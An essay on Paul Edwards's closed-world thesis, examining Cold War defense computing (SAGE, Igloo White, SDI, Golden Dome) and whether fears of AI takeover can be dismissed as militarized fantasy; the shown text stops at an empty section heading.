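# The Closed-World Thesis and the Reading of AI Takeover Fears as Militarized Fantasy

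## What the closed-world thesis says

The closed-world thesis is the historian Paul N. Edwards's claim, set out in *The Closed World* (1996), that American Cold War strategy and American computing, including artificial intelligence (AI), shaped each other. On his account, American leaders came to picture the planet as one arena that they could watch and manage from control rooms full of screens, and computers made this seem feasible. The military's pursuit of that goal in turn influenced computers, the sciences of mind that developed alongside them, and popular ideas about thinking machines.

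Some later readers point out that AI developed within a military vision of total control, and conclude that the fear of machine takeover (machines gaining power that people cannot take back) may be a product of the same vision, a militarized fantasy that needs to be explained more than answered. This further claim, the ideology reading, is not among the theses Edwards set out to defend, and evidence for his history is not automatically evidence for it.

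### Three theses

Edwards states his theses at the start of his book's opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*. The broadest concerns grand strategy, a nation's long-term political goals and the military means for reaching them. He argues that computers made much of American grand strategy possible, and that strategic problems in turn shaped computers, down to their design. In a preface passage quoted in Talbott's *Paul Edwards on the Meaning of the Computer* (1997), he complains that few people had noticed how much computers shaped the Cold War, and virtually no one had noticed how deeply the Cold War had shaped computers.

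Part of the thesis concerns money. In a passage from the second chapter, which the host of the podcast The Cache Flush read aloud in 2023, Edwards names the American armed forces as the most important driver of digital computing from the early 1940s to the early 1960s, even though universities and firms did most of the research. But influence ran both ways. Edwards remarks on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page that SAGE, the computerized American air defense system of the 1950s, began among academic scientists and engineers, spurred on by military money and world events. In *Eindämmung*, a German summary of the book, he describes a group of MIT engineers who were about to lose their Navy sponsor in 1948 and needed a new justification for their work. They drew up a fifteen-year, two-billion-dollar plan for military computing more than a year before the Air Force's air defense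 committee heard of their machine.

Another thesis links cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of processing information, to people and projects that the Second World War and the Cold War brought together. In Edwards's account, weapons systems were the link. An anti-aircraft gun or a warning network worked only if its crew reacted quickly, around the clock, and as predictably as its circuits, but human beings are slow and make mistakes. Designers therefore needed a psychology that described the operator in the same terms as the equipment. Edwards argues that such systems were a major source of the ideas and hardware from which both cognitive psychology and AI arose.

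Edwards's remaining thesis, the hardest to pin down, concerns cyborg discourse, his name for the language, techniques and practices that treat minds as information machines and machines as minds. A cyborg, or cybernetic organism, is a blend of organism and machine, and Edwards stretches the word to cover automated factories, film androids, AI programs and people with pacemakers. He holds that cyborg discourse was the subjective side of closed-world politics, because people who think of themselves as information processors fit more easily into large computerized systems. He also thinks the same language opened up new kinds of experience and identity, and that hackers and novelists made their own use of it, so he does not describe its effects as purely a loss.

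Edwards starts here with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether an interrogator could tell it from a person. Turing predicted that within fifty years a computer would fool an average interrogator at least three times in ten after five minutes of questions. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Edwards builds on this second forecast and says outright that forecasts of actual thinking machines are not his theme. This restriction matters for later readings of the book, because a history of how people came to talk about machines as minds can succeed whether or not any machine has one.

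### The disputes of the 1980s

Edwards describes the dispute that prompted the argument in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), an essay that summarizes the book's case. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a space-based defense against nuclear missiles that would depend on the most advanced computers and software ever built. That autumn the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program in advanced computing and AI. At the same time the public learned of a long, secret history of computer failures in the warning systems of NORAD, the North American air defense command. Edwards saw Reagan's shield as an ultimate version of the closed world, and he was struck by how warmly the public received it even though most scientists had rejected it as unworkable.

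Some computer scientists organized against it. Edwards dates Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to 1984 and traces it to opposition to these two programs. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace it to a 1981 internal mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where people worried about computer-aided nuclear war two years before Reagan proposed his shield. Their dating is safer because they worked from the group's archives and oral histories of seven key members. It slightly changes Edwards's account, since fear of nuclear war came before the case against particular programs.

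CPSR's case was mostly technical. Its members argued that software for SDI and Strategic Computing was likely to contain errors, so nobody should build the systems. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder, had worked on SAGE early in his career. The members also debated among themselves whether to object on moral and political grounds, and Lucy Suchman, who helped run the Palo Alto chapter, often led the discussion. In May 1985 the SDI office asked the computer scientist David Parnas to join a panel on computing for battle management, at $1,000 a day. Parnas (1988) subtitled his account of the affair in *SDI* "A Violation of Professional Responsibility".

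### Where the phrase comes from

Edwards took the term "closed world" from literary criticism. Sherman Hawkins, a Shakespeare scholar, used it for plays set in one bounded place, such as a walled city or the inside of a castle, where people try to break in or get out. The model plot is a siege, a form that goes back to the *Iliad*. The characters also have inner conflicts that parallel the one at the walls. Hamlet, caught between the power and the impotence of reason, destroys himself, while in the comedies someone like Malvolio takes the punishment and the trouble passes.

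The opposite of a closed world, in this scheme, is what the critic Northrop Frye called the "green world": a forest or a meadow, as in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where action moves freely between places, magic and nature intervene, and people on a quest restore a community. Edwards warns that the contrast will not play a central part in his book, though he returns to it for films; he notes, for example, that the heroine of *The Terminator* ends by driving toward the mountains. (The phrase has no connection with the "closed-world assumption" of logic and databases, the rule that a program treats any statement it cannot derive from its stored facts as false.)

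In politics, the matching image was containment, the American policy from 1947 of holding communism within its existing borders. Edwards reads containment as a metaphor as well as a policy, a picture of a sealed space surrounded by American power, and he explains well how unstable the picture was. Dean Acheson, then Undersecretary of State, argued for aid to Greece and Turkey by comparing countries to apples in a barrel, where one rotten apple would infect the rest. The comparison left unclear whether the United States was outside the barrel or one of the apples. American policy reflected both possibilities, with alliances and air bases abroad and surveillance and blacklists at home.

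The world of the Cold War was closed in three senses. Communist society was closed, a secretive empire surrounded by the free world. This was the sense the policymakers intended. The capitalist world was also closed, because it needed a shell against invasion and subversion. Finally, the globe as a whole was a closed stage, on which every local conflict counted as an episode in one struggle and nobody stood outside. Edwards documents this last sense with evidence from the Korean War. Acheson told the Senate that Korea mattered little for its own sake and that the point was to show that the United States would repel communist aggression anywhere. General Douglas MacArthur went further, telling the senators that America should "defend every place", which gave Edwards his chapter title. Truman had by then dismissed MacArthur, and Edwards concedes that the episode exposed a gap between the rhetoric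 and the limits of political will.

After the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, a nuclear "victory" had almost no value, and planners had no experience of nuclear war to learn from and no way to try it out. They turned to war games, statistical analysis and computer models, and each side tried to maintain a winning scenario without fighting. Edwards even argues that the simulations had, in an important sense, more political significance than the weapons. Computers also supported this politics by letting engineers build central control systems that worked in real time on a huge scale, and by giving officials a metaphor for world politics as a kind of system open to technical management.

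Edwards uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, technologies and practices that together supported visions of centrally controlled, automated global power. *We Defend Every Place* gives a deliberately mixed list of its parts, which includes mathematical techniques for modeling a piece of the world as a closed system, the computers that ran the models, the experience of politics as something with rules that one can manipulate, fictions of mastery through air power, and a vocabulary in which war is a game and command is control. Cyborg discourse has a parallel list, which centers on the computer as a mind-like object rather than as an instrument of analysis and control.

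### Why "discourse" and not "ideology"

Edwards spends more than a third of the opening chapter explaining the word "discourse", and he invites readers who dislike theory to skip it. This explanation is the part of the chapter that matters most for the ideology reading. Drawing on two philosophers, he uses "discourse" to mean a linked set of tools, metaphors, practices and institutions through which people interpret reality.

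In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein described language-games, in which words get their meaning from the actions that surround them. Pointing at a pedal and saying "That's the brake" teaches something only to a person who already understands driving and stopping. Edwards extends this idea to machines. The computer, the metaphors people draw from it and its operators' routines form one unit, and a historian who studies only the hardware or only the talk will misunderstand both.

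Wittgenstein said little about power, so Edwards draws on Michel Foucault, the French theorist who wrote histories of prisons and sexuality. Foucault saw discourses as competing in struggles among human groups. Edwards also takes from him the idea of a "support", an object that the people studying it partly invent. Foucault's example was the nineteenth-century campaign against masturbation by children, in which doctors and educators built a theory, a pamphlet literature and a style of bathroom architecture around the figure of the child. For Edwards, the supports of closed-world discourse include the war room and the cyborg soldier, and those of cyborg discourse include the intelligent machine and the Turing test.

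Edwards considered and rejected several alternatives to "discourse". He takes "ideology" from the critic Raymond Williams, who defines it as the set of ideas that arise from a given set of material interests. But the word can also mean illusion, suggesting that a dominant class keeps its place by spreading false beliefs, and Edwards reserves it for that narrower sense. "Paradigm", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for the models and exemplary experiments that organize a science, has the coherence and inertia he wants. He finds it too all-encompassing, however, because people can be fluent in several discourses, even conflicting ones, and no single one determines what they think. "Worldview" puts too much weight on subjective experience and too little on technology and material conditions. He also distinguishes his approach from that of sociologists who study the "social construction" of technology.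 They explain how society makes machines, he says, and he also wants to explain how machines make social worlds.

Two of his statements about truth are hard to reconcile. He says that he intends "discourse" to be more neutral than "ideology" about whether beliefs are true or false. Some pages later, summarizing Foucault, he writes that "power determines what can count as true and false". His summary of Wittgenstein is similar, since it says that a community's practices of justification make a statement true. The remark about power could mean only that powerful institutions settle which statements people accept, a sociological observation that a neutral historian can make. If it means instead that power is all there is to truth, he loses both his neutrality and any basis for saying that the powerful are wrong about something.

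Edwards's practice favors the modest reading. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Edwards treats this figure as false, rather than as true within its discourse, and cites a Senate report and reconnaissance flights as evidence. On this reading, placing a belief inside a discourse explains where it came from and what role it played, but whether it is true is a separate question that needs separate evidence.

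### Whose fantasy, and of what

The ideology reading relies on the word "fantasy", which in the chapter refers to the belief that control will work. Edwards asks what allowed the "fantasy of global control through high-technology armed forces" to last throughout the Cold War at the highest levels of government. In a later chapter that Talbott quotes, Edwards describes the automatic control that SAGE's backers promised as "largely an illusion", and the closed world as a "leaky container" that its keepers were constantly patching. He faults the planners for overconfidence in their machines. People who fear machine takeover have nearly the opposite worry, that those in charge will lose control of what they have built.

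The disputes of the 1980s followed the same pattern. Backers of missile defense expected the computers to work, while CPSR's members expected them to fail. Finn and DuPont describe the group as resisting closed-world thinking by asking how real systems, with their bugs, get built. These critics feared faulty software, not machines with aims of their own. Still, the decade's alarm about computers escaping human control came largely from opponents of the closed world.

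Edwards's text does give the ideology reading some support. He lists fantasies about robots and intelligent machines among the elements of cyborg discourse. He also writes of an "ideology of apocalyptic struggle", and he means "ideology" as a criticism, because the struggle drew attention away from poverty and oppression inside the United States. He finds images of the closed world in nearly every element of *The Terminator*, whose villains are a defense computer and its killing machine. A defender of the ideology reading can say that the apocalyptic frame survived the Cold War and that intelligent machines have replaced the communist enemy.

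The reading of takeover fears as militarized fantasy has two premises and two conclusions. The premises are that AI took shape within closed-world and cyborg discourse, and that stories of machine takeover reuse the imagery of that discourse, with a central computer connected to everything and a final battle that nobody can avoid. The first conclusion is that the fear comes from the discourse and not from any fact about machines. The second is that people should therefore discount the fear, or turn their concern to those who pay for the machines and use them. Edwards's history, if it is sound, supports the first premise, and his film criticism helps support the second. Both conclusions are additions to Edwards's work. The first requires showing that people would not have had the fear without the discourse. The second relies on a debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its support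 because its causes had no connection with its truth. That argument has to address the case for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend), which people can state without mentioning films or the Cold War.

### Reception and evidence

Historians had left a good deal of room for a book like *The Closed World*. Rosenzweig (1998), in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, observed that the standard textbooks on the postwar United States barely mentioned computers. The book was reviewed in several fields, by Pickering (1996) in the history of science journal *Isis*, Usselman (1997) in *Technology and Culture*, and Weiss (1998), over six pages, in *Minds and Machines*. Jon Guice, writing in Westwick's *Selected Bibliography* (1997), found the existing literature on the history of computing large but almost entirely internalist, meaning that it explained machines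 by earlier machines. He praised the book's intricate account of how science, technology, geopolitics and political culture evolved together, but his notice is too brief to test any of the links.

The trade press was less enthusiastic about the theory. Flood (1997) recommended the book for its history of military spending on computers and told readers they could accept or ignore its larger claim that Cold War strategy, cyborgs and films all belong to one discourse. This reading is reasonable, since the record of who paid for which machine does not depend on the interpretation of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Neither Guice nor Flood draws any conclusion from the book about whether intelligent machines could be dangerous.

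Talbott admired Edwards for placing the computer within a larger history of meaning, which few others had tried to do, but he also raised the more serious doubt. He argued that people had been learning to live inside abstractions long before SAGE. Mathematicians and logicians had already built self-contained formal worlds that fit reality about as awkwardly as the radar operator's screen did. If he is right, the Cold War funded and equipped an older habit rather than creating it. The claim that strategy and computing shaped each other is compatible with his argument. But the stronger suggestion, that closed-world thinking about minds and machines is a Cold War product, needs some comparison with earlier periods or other countries, which a history of Cold War America is not designed to provide.

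The evidence for the thesis varies in kind and strength. Edwards documents the language of containment with official papers, such as Clark Clifford's secret 1946 report to Truman, the National Security Council's paper NSC-68 and the Senate hearings on MacArthur, which show well enough how leaders talked to one another and to the public. For the machines he uses budgets, project histories and design decisions, which can show that a sponsor's needs influenced the engineering. His chapters on wartime psychology and on AI trace people, laboratories and grants. These records establish who worked with whom and who funded the work, but they are weaker evidence of whether the money changed what the researchers thought. The longest chapter, some fifty pages on minds, machines and subjectivity, leans on science fiction. Novels and films can show that an image was in circulation, but Edwards needs independent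 support from the other records to show that a general or a programmer acted on it.

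## Histories of defense systems, from SAGE to Golden Dome

Histories of weapons systems provide the strongest evidence for the closed-world thesis, because a reader can compare the promise of automatic control with what the machine actually did. Edwards relies on SAGE, the Vietnam War bombing campaign Operation Igloo White, and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, began in 2025, almost thirty years after Edwards's book came out. He could not have picked it to suit his argument, so it is a useful check on the cases he did pick.

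### How SAGE worked

Continental air defense is largely a problem of keeping track of aircraft. There may be hundreds, each radar covers only some of them, and defenders must work out which are unknown and which fighter can reach them in time. Before SAGE, crews read positions off radar scopes and telephoned them to a center, where other crews marked them by hand on a Plexiglas board. They could not have kept up with a large, fast raid.

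SAGE replaced the phone calls and the board with computers. When a radar picked up an echo, a machine at the station combined it with the antenna's direction and any reply from the aircraft's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio query. The machine converted this information into digits and sent them over an ordinary telephone line at about 1,200 bits per second, giving positions to a quarter of a mile.

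The line ended at a direction center, a four-story concrete block with three and a half acres of floor. It housed an IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7, which is still the largest computer anyone has built from separate components. The computer compared each new report with the aircraft it was already following, merged reports from overlapping radars, and linked successive positions into a track, a running record of an aircraft's location, speed and heading.

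The tracks appeared on the operators' screens, and an operator selected one by pointing a light gun at it and pulling the trigger. Operators checked tracks against filed flight plans and got altitudes from height-finding radars. If an aircraft still looked hostile, an officer assigned an interceptor to it. The computer calculated an interception course and updated it as the target moved. Controllers could pass the course to the pilot by voice, and in later interceptors a radio link sent it directly to the autopilot. A few combat centers, ranked above the direction centers, each used a smaller version of the computer to supervise several sectors.

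The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was, as its name suggests, only partly automated. Its computers tracked aircraft and did the geometric calculations, while people decided which aircraft were enemies and what to send against them.

### From a flight trainer to an air defense network

SAGE's computer descended from Whirlwind, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began for the Navy during the Second World War as the core of a flight trainer. Because a trainer has to respond while the pilot is flying it, Jay Forrester, who led the project, needed a machine that could keep up with events in real time. Most early computers worked through a job and delivered the answer afterwards. Whirlwind was running by 1951. It was the first computer to use magnetic-core memory, which stores each binary digit in the magnetization of a tiny ring.

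By then the Navy had lost interest. *Three from Whirlwind*, an account on a personal website, estimates that Whirlwind took up roughly 20 percent of the Office of Naval Research's research budget in 1948, with no foreseeable naval use. That figure needs a better source, but the rest of the story is better supported. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 prompted the Air Force to set up a committee on air defense under the MIT physicist George Valley, and Valley and Forrester proposed Whirlwind as the prototype for a national network. MITRE (1972), a history of the nonprofit company that grew out of SAGE, dates the committee to 1950 and the founding of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which took in the Whirlwind group, to 1951.

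Lincoln's engineers tested the idea on a small scale with the Cape Cod System, which covered southern New England. Three long-range radars, eleven smaller ones that filled the gaps and three height-finders sent data to Whirlwind by telephone line. The first tests, in September 1953, used only simulated data. Later ones used American B-47 bombers to play Soviet raiders, with real fighters taking off from four bases. The trials showed that a machine with core memory was fast enough, and IBM turned the design into a production computer. The first direction center opened in June 1958, and about two dozen more were in service by the early 1960s.

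The University of Michigan offered the Air Force a rival to SAGE called ADIS, an analog improvement on its existing radar defenses. *The Air Force Goes Digital*, a student thesis (Rozee, 2015), argues that large parts of the service would have preferred ADIS because it suited their traditions and they did not trust an expensive, untested digital machine. In this case, the engineers already had the machine and the vision, and they had to persuade the generals. Edwards says much the same about SAGE's academic origins, so Rozee's evidence supports Edwards's claim that engineers and the military influenced each other. The evidence is harder to reconcile with looser summaries in which military ideology simply produced the computer.

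### What SAGE cost and what it left behind

Flood, drawing on Edwards's book, reports that IBM built 56 SAGE computers at $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion in total, not counting radars, buildings, telephone lines and aircraft. Each center had two computers, one working and one in reserve, so 56 could equip at most 28 centers. At its peak, SAGE paid for 7,000 IBM employees, a fifth of the company's workforce. Flood also writes that IBM got over half its income in the 1950s from defense work. This seems too high for a company that still earned most of its money from punched-card machines, and is more plausible as a share of IBM's electronic computing business.

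SAGE left a large technical legacy. Flood lists core memory, video displays, light guns, data transmission over telephone lines, computers working in pairs, and the first networks of computers that exchanged data automatically among the things invented for the project. Some of these came from Whirlwind, and An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at RCA were also working on core memory at about the same time. SAGE's own contribution was to make such devices work together reliably and in quantity. IBM then used its experience of real-time systems to build SABRE, the reservation network for American Airlines.

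On a commercial reading of this history, SAGE was an enormous subsidy through which IBM learned to build large computer systems. This reading fits Edwards's claim about money very well, and it does not require anyone at IBM to have believed in a closed world.

### Whether SAGE could have defended anything

Edwards argues that SAGE mattered less as a defense than as a model of automated control. In Flood's summary, taxpayers were really funding a demonstration of what computers could do in war. Other Air Force command systems followed the same pattern. They were called the "Big L" projects, after the letter in their project numbers (SAGE was 416L).

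The evidence on SAGE's military value is mostly unfavorable. SAGE tracked aircraft, but the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, ten months before the first direction center opened. According to Flood, most of the centers stood above ground on bases of Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, and Soviet planners would have attacked those bases first. The centers' walls could withstand a blast pressure of five pounds per square inch, which a one-megaton bomb exceeds even some miles from the explosion. The Air Force planned underground centers with a newer, transistor-based computer but canceled the computer. One bunker opened in Canada in 1963 with the old vacuum-tube machine.

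SAGE was also vulnerable to jamming. A bomber can carry transmitters that fill a radar receiver with noise, and a computer cannot recover an echo that the radar never picked out. The Cape Cod trials could show that Whirlwind kept up with real aircraft, but nobody could rehearse jamming that the Soviet Union had not yet used. SAGE never faced a raid, so how well it would have worked under Soviet jamming remains unknown.

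Flood goes further and says that SAGE "didn't work – and was never meant to". He argues that secret American strategy relied on striking first, which would have left SAGE to deal with a weakened counterattack. But that is still a military job, and arguably one that SAGE could have done better than stopping a full surprise raid. SAGE may have had an alarming purpose and a misleading public explanation without being a sham.

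SAGE has other points in its favor. When the Air Force chose it in the early 1950s, bombers were the only way to deliver an atomic bomb across an ocean. The Soviet Union kept long-range bombers after it had missiles, and SAGE stayed in service into the 1980s. Its long service is weak evidence that it was useful, since armed forces keep many systems out of habit, but SAGE did give the United States a continuous picture of its airspace.

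This leaves the question of why the Air Force kept opening centers after 1957. Edwards argues that SAGE sustained a belief in total defense that leaders found politically and psychologically valuable. A more mundane explanation is that the contracts were signed, the buildings were half finished and thousands of people had jobs. IBM's 7,000 employees fit both explanations equally well. Deciding between them would require the Air Force's budget deliberations from those years, not a general account of Cold War attitudes.

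Other writers judge SAGE a success because it ran and because so much later engineering came out of it. Redmond and Smith wrote their history in 1967 on a grant from MITRE, and in its foreword to the published version, *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975), the company wrote that "Whirlwind begat SAGE". Jacobs (1986) told the story as a participant in *The SAGE Air Defense System*, with chapters on Whirlwind, the Cape Cod tests and the contributions of the Air Force's own research center in Cambridge. In a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, Edwards (2021) recommended Redmond and Smith's work alongside his own, together with a memoir by Valley and a 1957 paper in which three of SAGE's engineers described the system. The engineers are the best witnesses to how the machine worked, but they are less reliable on whether the country needed it, because they had careers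 and an employer to defend.

### Igloo White and the price of a truck

Edwards opens *We Defend Every Place* with Operation Igloo White, in which the Air Force tried to automate an entire bombing campaign. From 1967 to 1972 it scattered thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in southern Laos, which North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. The sensors looked like twigs, plants and animal droppings, and they picked up engine noise, body heat, motion and the smell of urine.

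Their signals went to a center at Nakhom Phanom in Thailand, where IBM computers displayed each detection as a white "worm" crawling across a map grid. Once the computers had the worm's speed and direction, the center radioed coordinates to jets on patrol, whose navigation systems flew them to the right grid square. The center could also release the bombs while the pilot watched. The sequence normally took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target. One technician told visitors, "We wired the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine".

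The Air Force claimed over 35,000 trucks destroyed, each carrying about 10,000 pounds of supplies. Edwards gives the cost as near $1 billion a year and says that a conservative estimate, even on the official count, would be around $100,000 per truck. He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to redo. Five years at $1 billion is $5 billion, and

$5,000,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ $143,000 per truck.

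The $100,000 figure requires total spending of $3.5 billion, which is three and a half years at the full rate or five years at $700 million. Six calendar years at the full rate, from 1967 through 1972, would give about $171,000. His number is therefore low, as he says, but the right order of magnitude. A truck and its load were worth at most a few thousand dollars. If they were worth $5,000, the Air Force was spending nearly thirty times the value of what it claimed to destroy.

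In 1971, a Senate subcommittee that doubted the Air Force's count of destroyed trucks compared one year's total with the embassy's estimate of North Vietnam's trucks. The comparison is damaging but not quite conclusive, because the embassy was estimating how many trucks the country had at one time, while the Air Force was adding up losses over a year, and North Vietnam could import replacements from its allies.

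The reconnaissance flights are better evidence, because planes went out by day to look for the wrecks and rarely found them. Officials said the enemy had dragged them into the jungle overnight. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with recorded truck noise and bags of urine, draw the bombs onto empty stretches of road, and then drive through. If half of the claimed kills were real, the cost per truck destroyed doubles to $286,000, and if only one in ten were real, it rises to about $1.4 million.

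Cost per truck is only a partial measure, since supplies that cost little in a warehouse can be worth a great deal at the front. But the wider results were no better. Officials credited Igloo White with destroying up to 90 percent of the equipment sent down the trail, but in 1972 North Vietnam still mounted a major offensive with tanks and artillery. The United States lost an estimated 300 to 400 aircraft in the operation. The Air Force reported that it also drove 13,000 civilians from their homes, a figure Edwards considers low.

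The case shows how a control system can supply the evidence for its own success. A worm that vanished from the screen might have meant a wrecked truck, a parked truck, a smashed sensor or a tape recorder that someone had switched off. Staff in the center could not tell these apart, and every incentive favored counting a wrecked truck. Edwards relies mainly on two books and two magazine articles from the 1970s and 1980s, so a historian working from Air Force files might well revise the numbers, but the failure to find the wrecks would be hard to explain away.

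Edwards sees the operation as a small-scale version of how Washington ran the whole war. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and his assistants chose bombing targets from the Pentagon and set the weather conditions under which pilots could fly. To explain this centralization, Edwards relies on Martin van Creveld's history of military command, which names better communications and computers, new methods of cost analysis, and the need for tight control of nuclear forces to prevent accidental war. The last cause fits poorly with an account centered on fantasies of global power, because officials who centralize control for fear of accidental war may be responding sensibly to a real danger, even if the habit does harm when it spreads to truck convoys in Laos.

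### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) applied the same ambition to nuclear missiles, with computers that would have had to manage the battle in minutes. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan refused Soviet demands to confine SDI to the laboratory, and the talks collapsed. SDI never deployed a shield, so it gives historians weaker evidence than Igloo White does. It left speeches, budgets and a fierce argument among scientists, but no combat results to check.

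Edwards wrote in 1996 that Cold War computer systems formed "a dome of global technological oversight". On January 27, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "The Iron Dome for America", which referred to Reagan's effort and called for defenses against every kind of missile from any adversary. He soon renamed the project Golden Dome. That May he priced it at $175 billion and promised it within three years. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the program, has since raised the price to $185 billion and moved completion to 2035.

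In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares independent cost estimates for Congress, published a very different estimate of about $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and operate for 20 years a system with roughly the capabilities in Trump's order. Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 percent of the total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's reasoning at length.

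An intercontinental missile is easiest to find and hit in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. An interceptor can reach it in that time only from a low orbit, 300 to 500 kilometers up. Satellites that low keep circling the Earth, so most of the fleet is always out of range of any one launch site. To stop ten missiles launched together, with two shots at each, 20 interceptors must be within reach at any moment, and CBO calculates that this takes 7,800 in orbit. Thin air at that height drags the satellites down, so each lasts about five years, and maintaining the fleet for two decades takes some 30,000 satellites. At $22 million apiece, that is $660 billion, most of the $743 billion that CBO allots to this layer. The layer costs about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

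Cheaper rockets would make little difference, since launches make up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost. CBO also warns that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

The official $185 billion figure and CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate are hard to compare, however. The Pentagon has not published its design, so CBO priced a notional system. MeriTalk's *Sen King*, a report on a Senate hearing of September 29, 2026, quotes CBO's David Mosher as saying, "We did not estimate the cost of [the DOD] system at all". The official figure also covers a shorter period and may leave out interceptors that the services buy from their own budgets. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute projects a cost of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion depending on what gets built, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over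 20 Years, CBO Says*.

The Pentagon is starting with a much smaller system than the one ordered. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein described a first phase, due by 2028, that would connect existing weapons to deter a strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. A second phase, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet.

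Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026, an eighth of the official price. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion more for 2027, but 98 percent of that depends on a special budget bill that Congress must pass separately. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome without funding (Novelly 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). On November 30, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* reported that defense officials had dropped several companies from the competition for space-based interceptors after poor results at the first milestone. SpaceX lost its place in the work on satellite-control software but was still competing for the hardware.

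The strongest technical criticism comes from the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026). In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, they estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion (in 2025 dollars) on missile defense over seven decades without demonstrating that any system can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They see no prospect of a defense against a major Russian or Chinese strike. Even the limited attacks that more modest proposals address look hard to stop. They cite estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles, and that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 with about 100 warheads. Both exceed the ten simultaneous launches that CBO's orbital layer could handle, so ground-based interceptors would have to stop the rest amid decoys.

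Supporters reply that rockets, sensors and satellites have improved greatly since the 1980s. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, concedes that there are many technical challenges but expects American industry to solve them. Even an imperfect defense may discourage a small strike, because the attacker cannot be sure which missiles will get through. The same uncertainty can lead a rival to build more missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines strategic stability as a state in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to enlarge its arsenal, and CBO expects that some adversaries might well enlarge theirs.

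### A continuing discourse or a recurring problem

In each of these projects, officials promised that sensors, computers and a control center would master a vast space, and independent observers found much less than the officials had promised. Golden Dome also inherits directly from SDI, since Trump's order refers back to Reagan's effort. The repeated promise and the reference to Reagan are good evidence that this way of talking survived the Cold War.

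But governments keep returning to missile defense because other governments keep building missiles, a reason that has nothing to do with discourse. The Soviet Union had its own antimissile system around Moscow, and Trump borrowed the name "Iron Dome" from an Israeli system that intercepts short-range rockets. Central control rooms predate both the Cold War and the digital computer. In 1940 the British sent radar reports by telephone to a filter room, plotted them on a table and directed fighters by radio, because the fighters had too little fuel to patrol everywhere. SAGE automated a similar arrangement. Anyone who has only a few minutes to meet an attack across a wide area will probably build something like it.

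A recurring military problem explains why such systems exist and would account for a limited defense against North Korea. It does not explain why leaders vow to stop every missile from every enemy when CBO calculates that a $1.2 trillion system would fall well short of that, or why officials counted Igloo White a success. The closed-world thesis better explains the promises and the handling of bad news, while the recurring problem better explains the basic design of the machines.

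One test of Edwards's account is how officials respond to disappointing results. Igloo White's managers explained away the missing trucks. Golden Dome's managers have narrowed the first phase, delayed completion by several years and cut contractors who missed a milestone. This looks like ordinary engineering management, though the promise they are working under was made by politicians, not engineers. It is an early reading, and most details of the program are secret. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some members of Congress found the Pentagon's information inadequate, and that a new law requires yearly reports on the system's design, cost and schedule. If those reports show officials claiming more for the shield while its tests fail, Edwards's account will look stronger.

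One useful lesson of these histories for the reading of takeover fears as ideology is that institutions can deceive themselves for years about how much their machines control. That would be a reason to distrust assurances that a new system is safely under control, but not to distrust people who doubt those assurances.

### What chosen cases can show

SAGE shows that a military project could shape the design of computers. Its engineering records let a historian trace how the requirement to respond while the bombers were still in the air led to components such as core memory. But Edwards chose his systems because they illustrate the closed world vividly, so they cannot show how much of computing developed this way.

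The history of computing would look different from another starting point. In 1951, the year Whirlwind began running, the British catering company J. Lyons began using a computer called LEO for its bakery accounts. A historian who started with LEO, moved on to payrolls and airline reservations, and ended with the personal computer could make computing look like a branch of office management while describing every episode accurately. SAGE would still appear in that history, because SABRE drew on it, but as a source of techniques for business.

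Counting computers does not settle the matter either. SAGE accounted for 56 of the several thousand computers in use in the United States by the early 1960s, but those 56 were among the most ambitious machines of their time, and innovations in a few expensive computers can spread to thousands of cheap ones. To claim that the Cold War shaped American computing as a whole, a historian has to combine the case studies with totals showing who paid for research, who bought machines, and which techniques moved from military to civilian projects.

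## Military funding records and early artificial intelligence

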